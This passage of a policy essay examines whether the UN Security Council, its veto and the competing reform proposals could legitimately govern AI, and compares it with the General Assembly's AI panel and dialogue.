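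That reply is an objection to letting the Assembly govern AI by simple vote, but it doesn't justify the present Council, because population can't justify a British or Russian veto. Christiano also thinks people should have equal power partly because their interests are roughly equally at stake. An engineered pathogen threatens people everywhere, so the case for an equal say is stronger here than in a trade dispute that matters greatly to some countries and hardly at all to others.

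### Missing regions

A council with very unequal votes could still include every part of the world. The second complaint is that this one does not. AI rules will affect regions differently, the argument goes, and a body tends to neglect interests that none of its lasting members share. Africa and Latin America have no lasting member, so the Council will probably neglect them. Africa has 54 UN members, some 1.5 billion people and three of the ten elected seats. Only four African states signed the Charter in 1945, when Britain and France ruled much of the continent. (The African Union's 2026 proposal for reform, the African Model, is a response to this history.)

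Some evidence suggests that the missing governments would ask for different rules. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy lists environmental harm and risks to African values among its four main categories of risk, as Okolo and Raji explain in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026). The strategy covers data centres' water use and the loss of indigenous knowledge, neither of which featured much in the Council's debates on AI.

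Many of the same countries are absent from AI diplomacy elsewhere. In 2024 the UN secretary-general's advisory body on AI looked at seven international initiatives outside the UN, including the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the declaration from the first AI Safety Summit. It found that 118 states took part in none of them and only the G7 countries took part in all of them. Nobody appears to have repeated the count since the General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to every member state, in 2025. The figure is evidence of exclusion from AI diplomacy in general, but it does not show that the Council is worse than the other forums. It also weakens the case for moving AI governance into a club of willing states.

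Defenders of the Council reply that the elected members already speak for their regions, and that a permanent seat would not guarantee attention to catastrophic risk. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) offers some support for the second point. It examines 35 speeches, press releases and statements by ten African governments and the African Union, along with national AI strategies. Every government presented AI as a route to development. When they discussed safety, they focused mostly on disinformation, privacy, bias and jobs, and said little about advanced systems that escape control or about the concentration of power. An African permanent member might therefore put less weight on catastrophe than safety researchers such as Yoshua Bengio would like. But public statements are only a rough guide to how a government would use a veto, and a region's claim to representation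 does not depend on its agreeing with safety researchers.

### Judges in their own cause

The third complaint applies the old legal maxim that nobody should decide a case in which they have a large private interest. A serious AI rule would restrain American and Chinese companies most. The veto lets the United States and China each decide whether the rule will restrain its own companies, so neither should have a veto over it. This complaint would remain even if the other two were fully resolved. If the Council had a seat for every region and votes in proportion to population, the United States would still be voting on rules for its own companies.

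The obvious objection is that the maxim is meant for courts, not legislatures. Members of parliament regularly vote on taxes they will pay themselves, and hardly anyone thinks this makes the taxes illegitimate. The objection is fairly strong when the Council makes a general rule, such as a duty on every state to have powerful models tested. But even then the comparison is imperfect, because one interested member of a parliament cannot defeat a bill alone.

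Rule by five veto-holders fails when the Council has to decide whether a particular American laboratory broke an AI rule and what should happen next. That is a court's work, and the United States could veto any sanction. The Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain from some votes, which suggests that its drafters understood the problem, but the requirement does not cover enforcement decisions. The objection is therefore strongest when the Council acts as an enforcer of AI rules. How far it applies to Britain, France and Russia depends on how much of the AI industry they have to protect.

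### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

An institution can be unfair in all three ways and still deserve some obedience. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a standard for deciding when a global body does. Normative legitimacy, in their view, gives people subject to an institution's rules a reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, even when they dislike a particular rule. They set the bar below justice because people disagree about what justice requires, and because refusing to support unjust institutions would leave no effective ones for making the world more just.

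They reject the two simplest tests. If legitimacy required every state's consent, dictatorships would have what they call a "legitimacy veto", and a government that does not represent its people has no legitimacy to pass on. If it required worldwide democracy, no institution could qualify, because there is no global public, press or electoral system to support one. Their own standard has five main parts:

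- **Consent.** Democracies that respect rights should continue to consent to the institution. Without this there is a strong presumption against it.
- **Minimal moral acceptability.** It must not persistently violate the least controversial human rights, such as physical security and freedom from slavery.
- **Comparative benefit.** It must provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and do so about as well as any feasible alternative.
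- **Institutional integrity.** Its conduct must not depart grossly from its own procedures and declared goals.
- **Accountability.** Outsiders must be able to find out how it is doing, and to challenge the terms on which it answers for itself.

An institution can fall short on some of these criteria and still be legitimate. Buchanan and Keohane treat moral acceptability, benefit and integrity as matters of degree, so an institution has a stronger claim to legitimacy if it meets more of them or meets them more fully.

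A Council that governed AI would have a mixed record on consent. Nearly every democracy belongs to the UN, but the Charter doesn't require members to reaffirm their consent, which Buchanan and Keohane suggest as one way to keep it current. If India, Brazil, Germany and Japan all opposed the Council's role in AI, there would be a serious case against it even with the five permanent members in favour. A single democracy's opposition would matter much less. Buchanan and Keohane argue that an objection from a state waging an unjust war does not discredit a body designed to restrain such wars, and the same presumably applies to an objection from a government that protects a reckless AI company. Yet if that government is a permanent member, it can use its veto to block the Council from acting.

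A resolution that only requires states to outlaw AI-built pathogens would easily meet the moral minimum. Sanctions are more likely to violate it. Buchanan and Keohane cite the Council's blacklists as an example of global rules that can harm individuals, and a list of engineers whom no company may employ would raise the same worry if those engineers had no hearing. The standard is more lenient about inaction. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", which is assuming that a body has a duty to do something merely because it could and nobody else will. But the UN's members gave the Council primary responsibility for peace and security, so if AI threatens the peace, the Council's members can hardly say that the duty belongs to somebody else.

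Integrity is the harder test for the Council to meet. Buchanan and Keohane presume an institution illegitimate if its procedures predictably undermine its stated goals. One of their examples is the Council itself, whose legitimacy suffers if its way of making decisions leaves it incapable of stopping large-scale human rights violations. A Council that promised to prevent AI catastrophe while two of its members could shield the leading developers would be open to the same objection. Maladministration is another danger. Under the Oil-for-Food Programme, the UN let Iraq sell $64.2 billion of oil to pay for food and other civilian goods while sanctions were in force. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates, and the Council's oversight bodies did not follow the UN's own procedures for accountability. A Council committee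 that licensed the sale of advanced chips would be an attractive target for the same kind of corruption.

Buchanan and Keohane observe that an institution can be highly accountable but to the wrong people, as the World Bank has traditionally been to its biggest donors. The Council answers mainly to its permanent members, who can block any resolution and cannot be voted out. Buchanan and Keohane also want institutions to give public reasons for important decisions, and independent researchers and campaigners to be able to check them. The Charter does not require a permanent member to explain a veto, though since 2022 the General Assembly has had a standing arrangement to debate each one.

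AI makes this part of the standard harder to meet. Companies hold much of the evidence about their own models, and a full report on how a model helps someone build a pathogen would be dangerous to publish. Buchanan and Keohane accept that openness sometimes does harm, but they argue for a strong presumption in its favour. The Council could perhaps meet the standard on this point by giving independent evaluators access to the models and publishing an edited version of their findings. It would first need technical expertise that it now lacks.

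### How the alternatives change the verdict

The comparative part of the standard matters most for AI, because it makes the Council's legitimacy depend partly on the alternatives to it, so that legitimacy can change even if the Council does not. Buchanan and Keohane say that an institution's legitimacy comes into question if a feasible alternative would bring significantly greater benefits, would not be too burdensome to adopt, and meets the same moral minimum.

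If the Council could ban AI-designed pathogens within a month and bind every state, while a treaty would take eight years and leave out forty states, the Council would have a good claim to make the rule despite its membership. If every state had already ratified a treaty with working inspections, a Council resolution would add little, and complaints about the five permanent members would matter much more. If the United States or China vetoed a limit on training the most powerful models, the Council would offer no benefit. Any alternative that worked would then be better, though a treaty without those two countries probably would not work.

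Buchanan and Keohane make an exception that seems to suit emergencies. An institution might fail one or two tests and remain legitimate if it has no feasible alternative, if life without it would be grim enough, and if there is reason to believe it has the resources and political will to correct its faults. Anyone who takes AI catastrophe seriously will grant that life without effective rules could be grim, but the condition about political will is harder to meet. States have enlarged the Council once, in 1965, by adding four elected seats, and they have never altered the veto. A defender of the Council would need evidence that this is about to change.

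The permanent members also have an incentive to keep rival institutions weak, which they are powerful enough to do, because the Council would then look better by comparison. Buchanan and Keohane partly guard against this by counting it against an institution when the people in charge could make it much more effective and steadfastly refuse. But their standard does not directly address governments that sabotage the alternatives.

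### Consent under unequal bargaining power

The simplest defence of the Council is that every member state agreed to the Charter. Christiano takes this defence seriously because he sees state consent as the best available link between individuals and international law, since states remain the most important institutions through which people can hold power to account on a large scale. But he thinks consent can bind a state fully only if it results from a fair negotiation among representative governments that treat one another as equals. Force, fraud, or pressure arising from large differences in economic and military power would undermine that consent.

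The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legitimate Political Authority in International Institutions*, which Christiano co-wrote, explains that the pressure arises because failure to agree usually harms a small, poor state much more than a large, rich one, and because the rich state can send a bigger team of experts to the talks. A country with no chip industry might accept foreign inspectors in its data centres because refusing would cut it off from advanced AI, while the United States could refuse the same terms and lose comparatively little. The first country's consent would be legally voluntary, even though it had no real choice.

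The Charter itself is vulnerable to this objection. Smaller states at San Francisco had to accept the veto, or there would probably have been no organisation, and more than 140 of today's members joined after the founders had fixed the terms. Staying out was legally possible but would have put most of them at a great disadvantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry treats legitimacy as a matter of degree, so a system resting on unfair bargains may still have some legitimacy, though not very much.

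Christiano's theory also limits when a state may refuse to cooperate. He calls some aims morally mandatory, including international security and avoiding environmental catastrophe, and thinks a state may refuse an agreement on these only if it can adequately explain why. It may argue that the agreement would not solve the problem, or that its share of the burden would be crushing or severely unfair. It may not go against the vast majority of scientific opinion, free-ride on other states' efforts, or block a workable solution by insisting on a different one. If preventing an AI catastrophe belongs on the list, a permanent member that vetoed a pathogen rule to spare its companies expense would fail this test, though a government that sincerely thought national regulators would do better might pass. Because experts still disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, it would be hard to show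 that a sceptical government was defying scientific opinion.

David Lefkowitz, another philosopher, thinks Christiano asks for too much. In *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (2016), he argues that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of the good they do, even if they are neither democratic nor the product of a free and fair agreement. By that argument, the Council could gain some legitimacy by acting effectively against AI-built pathogens, but not if it were permanently deadlocked. Lefkowitz also rejects global democracy because, he argues, people in different countries do not yet depend on one another enough for justice to require a shared legal order that substantially erodes state sovereignty. That premise would look weaker if a laboratory accident in one country could kill people in every other.

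### How little democracy might be enough

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas considered how much a world organisation could do with less democratic backing than a state needs. In *A Political Constitution for the Pluralist World Society?* (2005), he limited its tasks to securing peace and protecting human rights. He left energy, finance and the environment, which raise questions about who gets what, to negotiation among large powers and regional blocs that could represent their populations.

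Habermas conceded that no unbroken chain of democratic authority runs from national voters to the UN, and that giving campaign groups and national parliaments a larger role would not create one. He doubted that the UN needed one, because the issues it faces have become more legal than political. CounterPunch's *Examining the Progress of the United Nations Towards a Post National Constellation* (2022) quotes him as saying that this "weak legitimation" is enough only if the organisation keeps to "the most elementary tasks".

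Habermas's argument depends on a reformed Security Council working with a generally recognised International Criminal Court. The Council remains unreformed, and China, Russia and the United States have not joined the court. He also insisted that the world organisation carry out its tasks "non-selectively", which is difficult when each permanent member can exempt itself and its friends.

On this view, even a reformed Council could deal with only part of the AI problem. It could ban AI-designed weapons of mass destruction, because that is part of keeping the peace. But a worldwide cap on computing power would also decide which countries can build an AI industry, and Habermas reserved such distributive questions for bodies with fuller democratic backing. Most of the measures that might prevent a loss of control over AI raise the same questions.

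### Safety rules that protect a lead

The veto-holders' conflict of interest might also lead them to pass rules that restrain their competitors more than themselves. If the Council banned new training runs above a certain size but let companies keep their existing models, American and Chinese companies would still have the best systems, and no company in India or Brazil could lawfully build an equal. Expensive licences, or testing standards that suit the leaders' own methods, would have a similar effect more slowly.

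Okolo and Raji describe a general tendency for states and companies with superior resources to "cement their dominance over governance structures", which in turn strengthens their economic position. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) says that some countries already seek strategic advantage "under the guise of 'technology control'", meaning export controls. The conference is based in Beijing and many of the report's contributors work for Chinese companies or institutes, so this is close to China's case in the chip dispute. The controls are also national measures that never went through the Council. Neither source shows a veto-holder using a global safety rule to lock in its lead, and the American government has so far opposed global rules altogether.

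The usual reply is that the leading powers want to survive too. As the World Internet Conference says, AI risks cross borders and no nation can remain unaffected. A rule that drove excluded countries to develop dangerous systems in secret would endanger everyone, including Americans and Chinese, so the American and Chinese governments have a reason to offer terms that others will keep. Their rivalry is a further safeguard, because China would veto a resolution that froze an American lead. If a resolution suited both powers at the rest of the world's expense, seven elected members could stop it.

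I think the reply, however, shows only that the leading powers have a reason to want rules that work.

Two rules might reduce the danger equally but divide the burdens very differently, and a government's wish to survive gives it no reason to choose the fairer one. That wish also has less influence on a government that considers catastrophe unlikely, because such a government values a technological lead more than the protection a rule would provide. Other states could ask for terms that make a rule less likely to lock in the leaders' advantage, such as limits that cover the leaders' existing models as well as new ones, or an expiry date that forces the Council to vote again. With an expiry date, however, any permanent member could end the rule by vetoing its renewal.

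## What the G4, the African Union and their rivals propose

Since 2009 governments have discussed how to reform the Security Council in a series of General Assembly meetings called the Intergovernmental Negotiations (IGN). Nearly all say they want a larger Council with more members from Africa, Asia and Latin America. They disagree over whether any new members should be permanent and whether new permanent members should have a veto. The answers would determine which governments always have a vote on a binding AI rule and how many could each block it alone.

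The five main proposals come from four groups of states and one ambassador. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan, who call themselves the G4, support one another's bids for permanent seats. The African Union's proposal is called the African Model. The L.69 group, named after the document number of an old draft resolution, brings together developing countries from Africa, Asia, the Pacific, Latin America and the Caribbean. Uniting for Consensus, whose members include Italy and Pakistan, opposes new permanent seats for individual states. Kuwait's ambassador, who co-chaired the talks in 2025–26, has suggested assigning seats to regions instead of countries.

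### The proposals side by side

In January 2026, the G4 called for the Council to grow from 15 seats to 25 or 26 (Permanent Mission of India, *IGN meeting on Security Council reforms*, 2026). Six of the new seats would be permanent, with two for Africa, two for Asia and the Pacific, one for Latin America and the Caribbean, and one for the UN's group of Western European and other states. That leaves room for all four members of the G4 and two African countries. The other four or five new seats would be elected, with one or two of them for Africa.

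The African Model came later, although the demands behind it date from 2005, when African leaders agreed the Ezulwini Consensus and the Sirte Declaration. According to Sierra Leone State House's *Sierra Leone’s President Julius Maada Bio Calls For Renewed Unity And Action* (2026), the model came out of an April 2025 retreat in Freetown of the ten African governments that lead on the issue, and their ministers later endorsed it in Lusaka. Sierra Leone's ambassador, Michael Imran Kanu, announced in the African Union's *AFRICAN GROUP STATEMENT ON SECOND PLENARY MEETING ON INTERGOVERNMENTAL NEGOTIATIONS* (2026) that the continent's heads of state had approved it at their February 2026 summit. It was formally submitted to the IGN on 20 April, according to the Permanent Mission of Liberia (2026).

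The model would expand the Council to about 26 members, 11 of them permanent. Africa, which now has no permanent seats and three elected ones, would have at least two permanent seats and five elected ones. The model does not allocate the other new seats among regions, and Kanu told delegates that African leaders had never done so.

The African Union would choose Africa's permanent members and the General Assembly would then elect them. Several delegations asked how much choice that would leave the Assembly. According to the United Nations transcript of the session, Kanu replied that other members would keep their right to vote and that selection within Africa protects the continent's unity. He pointed out that the Assembly already elects African candidates whom the continent has agreed on in advance. That is true, but those members serve two-year terms, whereas a permanent member would keep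 its seat even if it disappointed people.

The L.69 group wants a Council of 27 seats. Its long-standing draft would add six permanent seats and six elected ones, with one of the elected seats rotating among small island states. Uniting for Consensus also wants 27 seats, but with all twelve additional members elected, according to the Free Press Journal's *UNSC Reform Cannot Remain Hostage To Interests Of A Select Few Nations*.

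| Proposal | Total seats | New permanent seats | Who fills the new seats | Veto for new members? | Votes needed for a resolution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today's Council | 15 | – | – | – | 9 |
| G4 | 25 or 26 | 6 | The Assembly elects | Not before a decision at a 15-year review | 14 of 25 in the G4's 2005 draft |
| African Model | About 26 | 6, at least 2 of them African | The African Union picks Africa's members; the Assembly elects | Yes, for permanent members, while the veto exists | 16 at today's ratio |
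| L.69 | 27 | 6 | The Assembly elects | Yes, for permanent members, while the veto exists | 15 |
| Uniting for Consensus | 27 | None | The Assembly elects | No | 17 at today's ratio |
| Fixed regional seats | About 22 | None, but 6 or 7 long-term seats | The Assembly elects, region by region | Yes, for the long-term seats | 14 at today's ratio |

"At today's ratio" means the number of votes a Council of that size would require to keep the current proportion of nine in 15. L.69's proposal of 15 votes out of 27 would set a slightly lower threshold than the present one. Pakistan would like a higher threshold and has suggested 17 or 18 votes in a Council of 26.

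### A veto after fifteen years, or at once

The G4's offer on the veto has drawn the most criticism from governments that otherwise agree with the group. Brazil explained the offer in mid-April 2026, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly*, an automatic transcript of the meeting. New permanent members should in principle have the same responsibilities as the old ones, but to get negotiations moving, they would not use the veto until governments had decided the matter at a review fifteen years later.

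African governments refuse to wait for the veto. Sierra Leone said on their behalf that a permanent member without one would be "permanent in name but unequal in practice". Saint Lucia, speaking for the L.69 group, called the result a hierarchy within a hierarchy, and Egypt warned of a second class of permanent membership. All of them would rather abolish the veto, but they argue that as long as five countries can block action on African wars, African permanent members should be able to do so too. In the discussion of the African Model, Kenya insisted that this position did not endorse the veto itself.

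Germany replied that two permanent members, Britain and France, have not cast a veto since 1989, so a country can hold a permanent seat without using the veto. It also thought that settling the veto question first would be the wrong order. This does not fully answer the objection, because Britain and France could still use their vetoes, and other members take that into account when they draft a resolution. They would not need to do the same for Nigeria or Brazil before the review, since neither could use a veto until then.

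African governments have a further reason to be wary. If the decision at the review required another Charter amendment, any of the five current permanent members could block it by refusing to ratify, leaving the new members without a veto even after the fifteen-year wait. The G4 could draft the reform so that new members acquire the veto automatically unless the review decides otherwise, but the five might then refuse to ratify the reform itself.

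Still, the "second-class" argument is a better reason to bargain for more than to turn the seats down. A permanent African member without a veto would take part in every negotiation, vote on every resolution and never face re-election, a position no African state has now. Most governments would still have a lower status than the permanent members, whether or not the new members had a veto.

The G4 is not entirely united on deferring the veto. India signs the group's statements offering to wait, but speaking for itself, it says that new permanent members must have the veto for as long as the veto exists. Its ambassador, Parvathaneni Harish, repeated this on 26 October 2026 and rejected permanent seats without a veto as second-class, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Ấn Độ phản đối đề xuất thành viên thường trực ‘hạng hai’*. The two positions can be reconciled, since deferring the veto is not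 the same as giving it up, but holding both leaves India free to choose between them later if it has to.

### The argument against any new permanent members

Pakistan objects to both plans on the grounds that "the problem cannot be the solution". It argues that if vetoes paralyse the Council, eleven or more veto-holders will paralyse it further. South Korea, another member of Uniting for Consensus, made the same argument, and some governments outside the group share part of the worry. The Nordic countries, for instance, support new permanent seats but want reform to produce fewer vetoes.

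Uniting for Consensus would also like to abolish the veto but, since it can't, it proposes adding more elected members to the Council. Pakistan pointed out that when the five permanent members agree, they need only four more votes to pass a resolution. In a larger Council with a higher voting threshold, they would have to persuade many more governments. Pakistan also expects that vetoing a text would do a permanent member more political damage, because it would be defying a larger majority.

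That last step is doubtful. In the same speech, Pakistan noted that vetoes have become more frequent since 2022, although the General Assembly now debates each one. If a debate in front of 193 governments does not deter a permanent member from using the veto, a dozen extra votes in the Council may not either.

The G4 and L.69 answer that adding only elected seats would leave the position of the five permanent members unchanged. India cites the expansion of the 1960s, which raised the number of elected members from six to ten and kept the permanent members at five. India concludes that the veto-holders' relative power grew. In one respect it did, because each veto could now override more members. But India leaves out that the five, when they all agreed, had needed only two elected members to pass a resolution, and since the expansion have needed four. More elected seats therefore make it harder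 for the permanent members to pass a resolution together, but do not stop any one of them from vetoing one.

Italy asked Kanu about a drawback of the African Model. Permanent members would make up about 42 per cent of the Council, up from a third, so a larger part of it would never face an election. Kanu replied that the ratio mattered, but less than correcting the injustice done to Africa. The African position is open to objection here, because someone who thinks the Council's legitimacy comes from accountability to the membership will rank these priorities the other way round.

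The positions also reflect rivalry and self-interest. Pakistan does not want India to have a permanent seat, and Italy would lose standing to Germany, South Korea to Japan, and Argentina and Mexico to Brazil. The G4 members would themselves fill the seats they say justice requires. These interests don't refute either side's arguments, but they help explain why the arguments have changed so few minds in seventeen years.

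### Seats that belong to regions

Fixed regional seats are a proposed compromise. As AlBanai explained in *Recent developments and current state of the Inter-Governmental Negotiation (IGN)* (2026), the Council would gain six or seven seats, each permanently assigned to a region rather than a country. The General Assembly would elect a state to each seat for a term longer than two years, and could re-elect it up to twice. While on the Council, that state would have all the rights of a permanent member, including the veto. Governments would review the arrangement periodically, and the Council would have no more than about 22 members.

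On paper, this proposal answers more of the objections to the Council than its rivals do. Every region would have lasting representation, new members would have equal standing while they served, and the Assembly could decline to re-elect a new member that misused its veto. The Assembly could not use this check during a state's third and final term, or against the existing five, which would not face elections.

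Its weakness is that each camp would have to accept something the other wants. Uniting for Consensus would get elected members instead of permanent ones, but would have to accept six or seven new vetoes. African states would get the veto but no permanent seats, and the African Group had already ruled that out in February, when it said that longer or renewable terms could not replace permanent membership. The G4 thinks discussion of bridging proposals should wait until governments are bargaining over a draft.

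### Article 108 and the expansion of 1963

Any of these plans would require an amendment to the UN Charter under Article 108. First, two-thirds of all General Assembly members, currently 129 of 193, must vote for the amendment. No veto applies to that vote. Then two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, must ratify it through their own constitutional procedures. In the United States, that involves a two-thirds vote of the Senate. The amendment then binds every member, including those that voted against it.

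So a permanent member that loses the vote in the General Assembly can still block the reform by never ratifying it, without having to refuse openly or give a reason.

Governments have nevertheless amended the Charter once to enlarge the Council. By 1963 decolonisation had more than doubled the UN's original membership, and the new African and Asian members wanted seats. On 17 December that year the General Assembly voted by 97 to 11, with four abstentions, to add four elected members and to raise the number of votes needed for a decision from seven to nine. Of the five permanent members, only China, then represented by the government in Taiwan, voted in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained. Yet all five ratified the amendment within two years, and it took effect on 31 August 1965.

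Reformers like this precedent because it shows that a permanent member may come to accept a reform it first opposed. Washington and Moscow were competing for influence among the newly independent countries, and neither had much to gain by being the one that shut them out. A united Africa might put China and the United States in a similar position now. But the 1963 amendment created no permanent seats and did not change the veto. It therefore supports the hopes of Uniting for Consensus better than those of the G4 or the African Union, which are asking the five permanent members to share privileges they have never shared.

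The dispute over a deferred veto also matters because the G4 needs African votes to reach the threshold in the Assembly. Without Africa's 54 votes, it would need 129 of the remaining 139, and the dozen or so core members of Uniting for Consensus could block that. The G4 ran into this problem in 2005, when it drafted a resolution that postponed the veto and asked the African Union to back it. African leaders held out for the veto, and neither group's draft came to a vote. An earlier plan, which the Assembly's Malaysian president Razali Ismail proposed in 1997, would have added five permanent members without a veto, and it also failed.

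### What the permanent members want

No permanent member opposes reform in principle. Each wants a different one, and several of their preferences clash with the packages on offer.

France comes closest to the G4 and the African Union. It has long supported permanent seats for the G4 countries and for African countries, and in April 2026 it said candidates could legitimately ask for every prerogative of a permanent member, including the veto. On the use of the veto, France proposes only voluntary restraint in cases of mass atrocities, not a change to the Charter's rules.

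Britain has also backed permanent seats for the G4 countries and for Africa. In its April statement, it favoured a more representative Council that can still respond effectively, but did not say whether new members should have a veto.

**Russia** wants more seats for Asia, Africa and Latin America. Its foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, repeated in September 2026 that Russia supports permanent seats for India and Brazil, An ninh Thủ đô reported. Russia is less supportive of adding Western members, which in its view already use their numbers as a "hidden veto" by denying resolutions the nine votes they need. That complaint weighs against adding Germany, and probably Japan. Russia considers limits on the existing veto unrealistic. It told the Assembly in September that reform must not erode the permanent members' prerogatives, according to allAfrica (2026).

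**China** says the purpose of reform is to end the over-representation of developed countries, and it supports special arrangements for Africa. On 22 October its ambassador, Fu Cong, went further and called regional, rotating seats fairer and more democratic than adding permanent or non-permanent seats (Global Times, *UN Security Council reform should address over-representation of developed countries*, 2026). This sounds like AlBanai's idea, except that Fu did not say whether such seats should carry a veto. China also holds that reform must preserve the outcome of the Second World War, which is hard to reconcile with permanent seats for Germany and Japan.

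The position of the **United States** is the hardest to determine. In September 2024 the Biden administration offered to support two permanent African seats, without a veto, and an elected seat for small island states. Whether the Trump administration stands by this offer is unclear. allAfrica reported that in the Assembly's debate in September 2026, the American side boasted of cuts to the UN's budget and staff and rejected international involvement in matters it considers national.

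Because the G4 countries are campaigning together, China could reject a package that satisfied France because it included Japan, and Russia could reject it because it included Germany. The US Senate might not approve a veto for African members. The five permanent members would have fewer objections to a reform limited to elected seats, but African Union members and the G4 would probably vote against it, and without African support it would struggle to reach 129 votes.

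### The talks in October 2026

At the UN's Summit of the Future in September 2024, world leaders promised to work towards a "consolidated model" of Security Council reform, a single outline built from the models that different groups had submitted. Governments have so far mostly read out their positions. The G4 sees the consolidated model as the last step before text-based negotiations, in which governments would negotiate the wording of one draft.

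On 28 July 2026 the General Assembly carried the intergovernmental negotiations (IGN) on Council reform over to its next session, as it does every year. India's ambassador, Harish, complained in Business Standard's *UNSC reform process cannot be held hostage by divisive interests* that seventeen rounds had produced no concrete result. ABC News' *A (permanent) seat at the table of power* (2026) reported that African leaders pressed their demand for permanent seats again in New York that September. A month later China's ambassador, Fu Cong, opposed any hasty consolidated model, any artificial timetable and any move to text-based talks before the parties reach a clear consensus. He also rejected any forum other than the IGN.

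That position suits anyone content with the present Council, because seventeen rounds have failed to produce a clear consensus among the G4, Africa and Uniting for Consensus. India called the obstruction a "disguised, de facto veto", according to IANS's *India decries 'disguised, de facto veto' preventing UNSC reform advancing* (2026). Pakistan told the Assembly on 26 October that new permanent members would create new centres of power and more paralysis, according to Geo News' *'Institutional paralysis': Pakistan urges abolition or curbs on UNSC veto power* (2026).

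African governments also differ on the next step. Sierra Leone's president wants to move to text-based negotiations, whereas the Gambia said in April that these would be appropriate only after consensus among all UN members. In the meantime, India is running against Tajikistan for a non-permanent seat in 2028–29, which would give it a vote on any AI resolution in those two years but no veto.

Nothing here suggests that the Council will be reformed soon. The 1963 amendment was simpler and faced no organised opposition of this kind, yet it took twenty months to come into force after the Assembly adopted it.

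### Who could block an AI measure

None of the groups mentioned AI when they presented and defended these proposals in 2026. Senegal perhaps came closest when it listed cyber threats and pandemics among the challenges that a fifteen-member Council "stuck in the past" cannot meet. The proposals' effect on AI therefore has to be inferred from the voting rules.

Suppose the Council considers a resolution that requires every state to have its most capable AI models tested for dangerous abilities. Five governments can veto it today, and the Uniting for Consensus plan would not change that. The G4's plan would keep the number at five for at least fifteen years, after which it might rise to eleven. The African Model and L.69 would raise it to eleven from the start. With fixed regional seats, eleven or twelve members could veto the resolution, and the Assembly could periodically replace six or seven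 of them.

The United States and China keep their vetoes under all five reforms, so the complaint that they would be judging rules for their own companies applies to every one. Abolishing the veto would resolve that complaint, and the African Union, L.69 and Uniting for Consensus all favour abolition in principle, but either country can block it under Article 108.

An additional veto matters only for measures that the present five are willing to let through, as they were with Resolution 1540 on terrorists and weapons of mass destruction. India objected to parts of that resolution, and with a permanent seat and a veto it might have blocked it or forced changes. A similar resolution on AI would run the same risk. But if the United States and China agreed on a cap that protected their lead, an Indian or Brazilian veto could block it. Whether more vetoes are desirable depends on whether one fears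 an unfair rule more than no rule. The case for extra vetoes is weak for engineered pathogens, where almost any ban would be better than none. It is stronger for limits on computing power, which would decide who may build an AI industry.

Pakistan has suggested requiring every Council member from a region to agree before the Council adopts a resolution about that region, which would add another way to block resolutions. The rule wouldn't apply to a general duty to test AI models, because that concerns no particular region. But sanctions against a laboratory in South Korea might need South Korea's consent if it were on the Council.

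Enlarging the Council would also affect the committees that carry out its decisions. These work by consensus, so every member, elected or permanent, has what India called an "effective veto". Kanu said that members have struggled to agree on who should chair the committees, and sometimes even on a routine press statement. A committee that licensed the sale of advanced chips, or listed companies for breaking an AI rule, would presumably also work by consensus. Any of its fifteen members could then hold up a decision, and after most of these reforms any of 25 or more could. Kanu thought the problem was one of political will and that technical fixes were available, as they were for the rotating presidency. He may be right about choosing chairs, but deciding whether a particular company gets its chips is more contentious, and the reformers' voting thresholds would not apply to it.

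## The case for governing AI outside the Council

Reform of the Council is years away at best, so governments that distrust it could govern AI through another body. Many developing countries prefer the General Assembly, where every state has one vote and none has a veto. The US government wants no global regulator and would have each state build its own expertise. Both positions bypass the Council, but a fairer membership would not satisfy the US government, because it objects to any outside body having power over American companies.

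### A panel and a dialogue

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, world leaders promised to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue about governing it. The UN General Assembly adopted the details without a vote on 26 August 2025. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, said the consensus sent "a strong signal" that the UN was still relevant to new technology, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

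The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members, who serve for three years and do not represent their governments. The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), allows at most two members of any one nationality or affiliation and requires members to disclose conflicts of interest. The panel reviews existing research on AI's opportunities and risks and writes an annual summary report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It could report that certain models help a novice make a pathogen, but not tell governments to ban those models.

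The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners that lasts two days at most. The resolution placed the 2026 meeting in Geneva and the 2027 one in New York. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing one, write a summary of each meeting. In 2027 they must also consult governments and try to agree "common understandings" on priorities, which will inform a review of the Compact. During that review the Assembly may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. Both deal only with non-military AI, which excludes armies' autonomous weapons but probably not a terrorist's misuse of a commercial model or a company's loss of control over one.

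The agreement broke down in February 2026, when the secretary-general proposed the Panel's members and the United States demanded a recorded vote, calling the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United States lost by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay on its side, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Two Americans and two Chinese are on the Panel, according to The Republic, so the United States has as many members as the rules allow despite voting against it.

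By late November 2026 the two bodies had produced information and advice. The Assembly held a briefing on the Panel in June, and Bengio, one of the Panel's co-chairs, warned the Council in September. The co-chairs of the first Dialogue had written a summary that diplomats were already arguing over. That is a reasonable start for a panel nine months old. The UN's climate panel, founded in 1988, published its first assessment in 1990, and governments signed a climate treaty two years later. But climate also shows the limits of expert advice. Chesterman (2026) points out in *Architecture Without an Architect* that action on climate has remained difficult despite fairly clear scientific agreement. He thinks AI is harder still, because it moves faster and experts agree less.

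### What the Assembly can and cannot order

The Assembly can discuss almost anything under the Charter, but its binding powers mostly concern the UN's own affairs, such as the budget and what each state pays towards it. Otherwise it can only make recommendations, so it cannot order a state to stop a training run or stop selling chips. A recommendation on peace and security also needs a two-thirds majority, not counting abstentions.

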